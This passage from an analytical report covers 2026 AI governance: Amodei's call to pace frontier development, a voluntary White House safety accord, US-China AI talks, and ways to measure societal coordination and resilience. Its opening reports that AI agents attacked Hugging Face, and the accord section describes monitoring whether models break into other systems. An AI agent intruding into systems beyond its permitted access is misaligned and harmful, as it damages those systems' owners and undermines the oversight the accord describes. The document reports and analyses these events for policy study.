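In September, Amodei (2026), the head of one of those companies, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

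The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to its employees' access, so they could check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei would support a slowdown only if China did not overtake the United States and its allies, so he also wanted tighter restrictions on selling chips to China.

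Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Either company could drop its public promise, and the promises covered access, not speed. Access is easier to promise because letting evaluators in takes away little of a company's lead, whereas slowing down alone could take away much of it. Companies may also need a government's permission to slow down together, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

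Others objected to the companies taking charge at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might benefit the leading company. Trump rejected the idea, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's development and keep it out of AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper's complaint is understandable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate while the United States withheld chips from it.

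Amodei's second essay moved from voluntary steps towards law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace in general. A law based on these principles could bind companies that never volunteered, but only in the country that passed it.

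### The White House accord

Trump refused to slow AI down, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety accord. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The monitoring must cover, among other things, whether models break into other systems.

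Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding on the companies and sets no penalties (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could decide for themselves what counts as safety. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord does leave open the possibility of making these steps law later.

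The accord has since gained deadlines, which members of the administration's AI task force announced when they met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that date too. Anyone can now see whether a company has missed a deadline, which was impossible with the September text, but a company that misses one still faces only embarrassment.

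Fierce competitors agreed on common oversight within weeks of Amodei's essay. They managed this by leaving out his main proposal, so the accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks just before the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The two presidents then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November. They did not say publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump played down the idea a few days later, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

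The presidents discussed AI again when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the new dialogue there, share ways of testing advanced models and establish the direct channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). It is less clear whether officials held the separate exchange that the September agreement called for. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but don't mention a working session or the opening of the channel.

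Two other results came out of Shenzhen, both vague. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not explain what they would be or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

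The military understanding is known only from Bessent's account. None of the written statements from the talks mention it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think-tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of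 nuclear weapons.

None of this is a treaty, and little of it would outlast the people who agreed to it. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A commitment meant to last for decades has to hold after both have left power. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

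### Did danger or rivalry shape the result?

The events of 2026 can be read as visible danger bringing rivals together. Amodei's essay, the accord and the incident channel all followed the attack on Hugging Face, and their contents also fit this reading. The accord covers models that break into other systems, and a hotline would be useful if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government could now assure the other that such a break-in wasn't a deliberate attack.

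But some of the cooperation began before the danger that supposedly caused it. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the same year as the understanding on nuclear weapons. Trump also had a domestic reason to appear cautious about AI. Shortly before the midterm elections, a Marist poll found that 65% of registered voters opposed having data centres built in their area. At the meeting where he signed the accord, he promised that companies would do more for communities near data centres.

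The other explanation is that competition kept the agreements weak. That would explain why the parties largely accepted measures that didn't hurt their position in the race and refused the rest. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect the competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for now.

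Rivalry can't explain all of the weakness. At the UN General Assembly in September, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, joined Trump in rejecting regulation in advance, although Argentina is not competing to build the most powerful models. Both men dislike regulation on principle. New agreements also often start out weak even when countries aren't competing. The 1985 ozone agreement did not limit any chemicals, yet it led to the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later.

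The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings. Danger helps explain why the companies and governments acted when they did, and rivalry and a dislike of regulation help explain why they promised so little. Neither country has accepted a limit that slowed its own progress or let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and rivalry would look less important if either did.

Whichever reading is right, this case can't show that AI has changed the underlying capacity to coordinate. The United States and China were rivals before modern AI, and nobody can observe how they would have handled an equally dangerous technology in a world without it. AI was also the subject of these talks, so it is easy to mistake a hard problem for a reduced ability to solve problems. Even governments exactly as capable as those of 1968 might struggle to agree on a technology that changes every few months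 and that inspectors can't yet measure.

It also isn't obvious that they did badly. The presidents of the two leading AI powers were promising joint guardrails about four months after the employees' letter, while Ireland waited three years for the UN to adopt a resolution based on its proposal. But a promise and a resolution are both easier than a treaty, so the comparison is little evidence of how either country will behave when an agreement requires it to give something up.

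## How would we know whether the capacity is rising or falling?

Like the AI agreements of 2026, any record of successes is hard to interpret, because it depends on how hard the problems were. Suppose a country faces 100 disputes in each of two decades. In the first decade, 80 are easy and 20 are hard, and it settles 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 78 in total. In the second, 40 are easy and 60 are hard, and it settles 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 62 in total. The country has become better at settling both kinds of dispute, yet its overall success rate has fallen by 16 percentage points. A run of easy problems could also hide a decline.

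Researchers could keep difficulty roughly constant by repeating the same kind of test, such as having an agency handle a similar mock emergency every few years. But the agency might get better at the exercise without getting better at real emergencies.

A single score would also have to combine abilities that can move in opposite directions. Suppose a government's score for reaching decisions rises from 50 to 70, while its score for keeping to them falls from 50 to 40. Its overall score rises to 55 if the two count equally, but falls to 47.5 if keeping to decisions counts three times as much. The parts also depend on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

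### Scoring a country before a disaster

Researchers can look for signs of preparedness instead of waiting for results. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from disaster research that divides resilience into three capacities. Coping capacity is the ability to absorb a shock and recover soon afterwards, for instance with emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for dangers and adjust to them. Transformative capacity is the ability to change the system itself, including its institutions. The framework counts transformative measures as part of adaptive capacity and adds a separate category, vulnerability, for background conditions that make a society easier to harm.

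Coping can conflict with the other two capacities. It preserves existing arrangements, while adapting may mean replacing them, so a country might cope well with each crisis but still never make an overdue reform.

To choose indicators, Gandhi and colleagues define the capacity they want to assess, consider what might produce it, and then look for a measurable proxy. They use hospital beds per person as a proxy for the strength of the health system, and the number of software developers on the website GitHub as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity specialists. The second choice shows how loose the connection can be, since many programmers know little about security. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection indicative and say future work should justify it.

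Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia's preparation for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. Some of the evidence conflicted. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score, and they couldn't say whether Australia was ready because they had no standard of adequate preparation or comparable results for other countries.

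The trial did not test deliberation or the ability to keep agreements. The nearest measure was a score of 80.1% for political and security risk, which combined government effectiveness with the risks of unrest, terrorism and armed conflict. It came from the Global Health Security Index, which also supplied much of the health data. The index's 2019 edition ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The country might have fared even worse with less preparation, but laboratories and written plans evidently don't guarantee that people will act together.

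*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) extended the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. It applied 16 indicators, such as whether users can halt an agent quickly and whether the company reports incidents publicly, to 21 of Microsoft's public documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience suited the company's products, as with verifying agents' identities, and weaker on emergency shutdowns, remedies for people harmed and limits fixed in advance. Yet risk thresholds, the indicator that includes such limits, had the most matching passages, so a company can write at length about a subject without committing to much.

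The study measures Microsoft's disclosures rather than its actions. Simons and colleagues suggest checking incident databases to see whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe failures.

### What was falling before chatbots

Measuring AI's effect requires a baseline from before people used it widely. The Liberal Democracy Index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, uses ratings by thousands of experts to score countries on fair elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found that the average score across countries peaked in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%. Weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and has fallen by 30%. Weighted by the size of each economy, it peaked in 2000 and has fallen by more than 36%.

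All three declines began about a decade or more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and two began before Facebook existed. The number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 in 2005 to a record 50 in 2021. It was 44 in 2025, but this isn't evidence that chatbots improved the situation. Nord and colleagues note that some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, left the count because they had become stable autocracies, and that later data may raise the recent figures.

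V-Dem's experts also rate deliberation, including whether leaders give public reasons for decisions and respect counterarguments. Between 2015 and 2025, deliberation worsened in 26 countries and improved in 11. In the decade to 2000, it worsened in nine and improved in 41. The later period includes years before and after ChatGPT's release, so these counts can't show whether the decline sped up after the release. Researchers could use V-Dem's yearly ratings to check.

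V-Dem's democracy ratings change between editions. The previous edition, which the think tank Carnegie Endowment cites, put the average person's level of democracy in 2024 back at that of 1985. The new edition puts the 2025 level back at that of 1978. Some of that decline reflects a sharp fall in the United States, but V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years every year, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

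Distrust of government also predates chatbots. In 1958, about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By spring 2022, about a fifth did.

Ignoring these trends would lead us to blame AI for too much. If trust was already falling by one point a year, a four-point fall in the four years after ChatGPT's release is no evidence that AI did harm. If trust fell eight points instead, the extra four could be due to AI, but they could equally be due to inflation, wars or the aftermath of the pandemic. Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline in 2025 mainly to the president's concentration of power, not to technology.

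AI could also be speeding up a decline that began before 2022. Where trust is already close to the level that cooperation needs, a small further loss could do great damage. AI was also in use before 2022, in the recommender systems that social media relied on. V-Dem measures democracy, which is different from coordination capacity, since a deadlocked democracy may coordinate less well than an autocracy that carries out its plans efficiently.

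### Separating AI from everything else

The cleanest way to measure how AI affects people is to give some of them access at random. Most such experiments, including the persuasion studies, are short. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a typical political conversation with a chatbot lasted 16 minutes.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) shows how a longer trial could work, though it did not study AI. During the 2024 US election campaign, the researchers assigned young adults to follow particular creators and later tested their political knowledge. Those assigned to political creators learned more. But people assigned to non-political creators also spent more time on YouTube, and the researchers attribute almost half of the knowledge gain to greater social media use and exposure to political content in general. A chatbot trial would also need a comparison group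 that is given something else new to use. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the effect of extra screen time for an effect of AI.

It is also hard to find people who don't already use AI. If 90% of the group with free access use a chatbot and 60% of the comparison group do too, a true effect of 10 points will appear as a difference of 3 points. And the trial would miss harm that affects both groups equally, such as a flood of AI-written letters that delays everyone's benefit claims.

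Researchers can sometimes estimate AI's effect by comparing places that adopt it at different times. Suppose trust in the council falls from 50% to 44% in towns where councils start using AI this year, and from 48% to 45% in towns where they will start in two years. If trust in the first group would also have fallen by 3 points without AI, then AI caused the other 3 points of its 6-point fall. That assumption fails if, for example, the first councils adopted AI because they were already in trouble.

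Research on Stack Overflow's decline similarly compared it with sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Public opinion is harder to study this way because AI-written posts cross borders. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, but Italians could still read what people elsewhere wrote with it, and four weeks is too short for institutions to change. The method also can't detect an effect that reaches everywhere at once.

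Comparing countries at a single moment gives even weaker evidence. Danes use generative AI more than Romanians and trust their government, parliament and legal system much more, by 28 to 45 points. But as Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) note in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, their study is descriptive, so it can't show that AI causes trust. Romanians trusted AI itself at least as much as Danes did.

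Experiments on individuals can miss harm to groups, such as the error shared by the engineers who started from one AI estimate. A group-level experiment would give AI to whole councils or villages and judge their joint decisions, much as the Habermas Machine trials did with small groups. But people in the same group influence one another, so their outcomes are correlated and each person adds less information. If 1,000 people live in 20 villages of 50 and the correlation within each village is 0.1, the study is about as informative as one with 170 independent people.

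Small effects are easy to miss. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four kinds of AI assistance in online discussions. On one attitude question, the largest estimated effect was 0.23 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate.

It would be wrong to flood a real benefits office with fake claims to find out when it fails, so researchers simulate overloaded institutions. In *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulated surge of AI-assisted manuscripts first affected academic journals at the stage where editors reject papers without sending them to reviewers. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) modelled agencies that use AI to review grant applications. Even at 85% deployment, the agencies returned to full operation only if the AI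 supplied more than one and a half times the capacity of all the human reviewers. Extra capacity also didn't guarantee legitimacy, which depended on whether the public accepted AI reviews.

Simulations can help find where an institution might fail first, but their numbers depend on their assumptions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which simulates an institution swamped by AI-written submissions, warns that its results follow from assumed ranges and are not estimates. It also leaves out how institutions would respond, such as by hiring staff or changing their rules.

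### What to measure

Whichever design researchers use, they should decide beforehand what would count as harm or benefit. These are reasonable predictions for five indicators:

| Indicator | If AI weakens the capacity | If AI strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust no longer follows how well institutions perform | Institutions that keep their promises gain trust, and others lose it |
| Range of proposals | More submissions but fewer distinct options | More distinct options, including from people who rarely took part |
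| Decision time | Longer backlogs, or quick decisions that ignore objections | Faster decisions with equally careful scrutiny |
| Ability to reverse decisions | Errors last longer, and staff can't work without the AI | Appeals succeed sooner, and staff can still take over |
| Compliance with agreements | More violations, or fewer that anyone detects | Fewer violations, and quicker detection |

A rise or fall in trust alone would be a poor test of this capacity. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people trusted results from AI search less than those from traditional search. That may be sensible, given how often AI assistants have misreported the news. Measuring only trust in AI could also make a benefit look like harm. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots whose opinions didn't match their apparent political side could reduce polarisation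 while making people trust AI less.

Records of violations can also mislead. If countries break a treaty 20 times a year and inspectors catch 30% of them, the official count is 6. If better inspection cuts violations to 10 a year and inspectors catch 80% of them, the count rises to 8. Researchers therefore need to estimate how many violations inspectors miss.

The ability to reverse decisions may be the easiest of the five to test directly. In a planned exercise, an office could switch off its AI system for a day and see whether staff could still process claims and correct errors.

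### How firm is the evidence that AI builds resilience?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, covers AI's uses for defence as well as its dangers. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI can find software flaws before attackers exploit them, help detect outbreaks and improve disaster forecasts. It might also strengthen institutions by making government more transparent and by making it easier to coordinate and to check that people follow rules.

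The evidence for these claims is uneven. In cybersecurity, AI agents have already found previously unknown flaws, and one of Google's reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025. The claims about institutions rest mostly on research about what AI could do, not on measured improvements. Bengio and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI-related dangers, and many of their examples come from earlier dangers that did not involve AI.

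They also warn that the same tools can help attackers. A system that finds flaws for a hospital can find them for a criminal, and one that helps a government understand large amounts of data could also help it watch its citizens.
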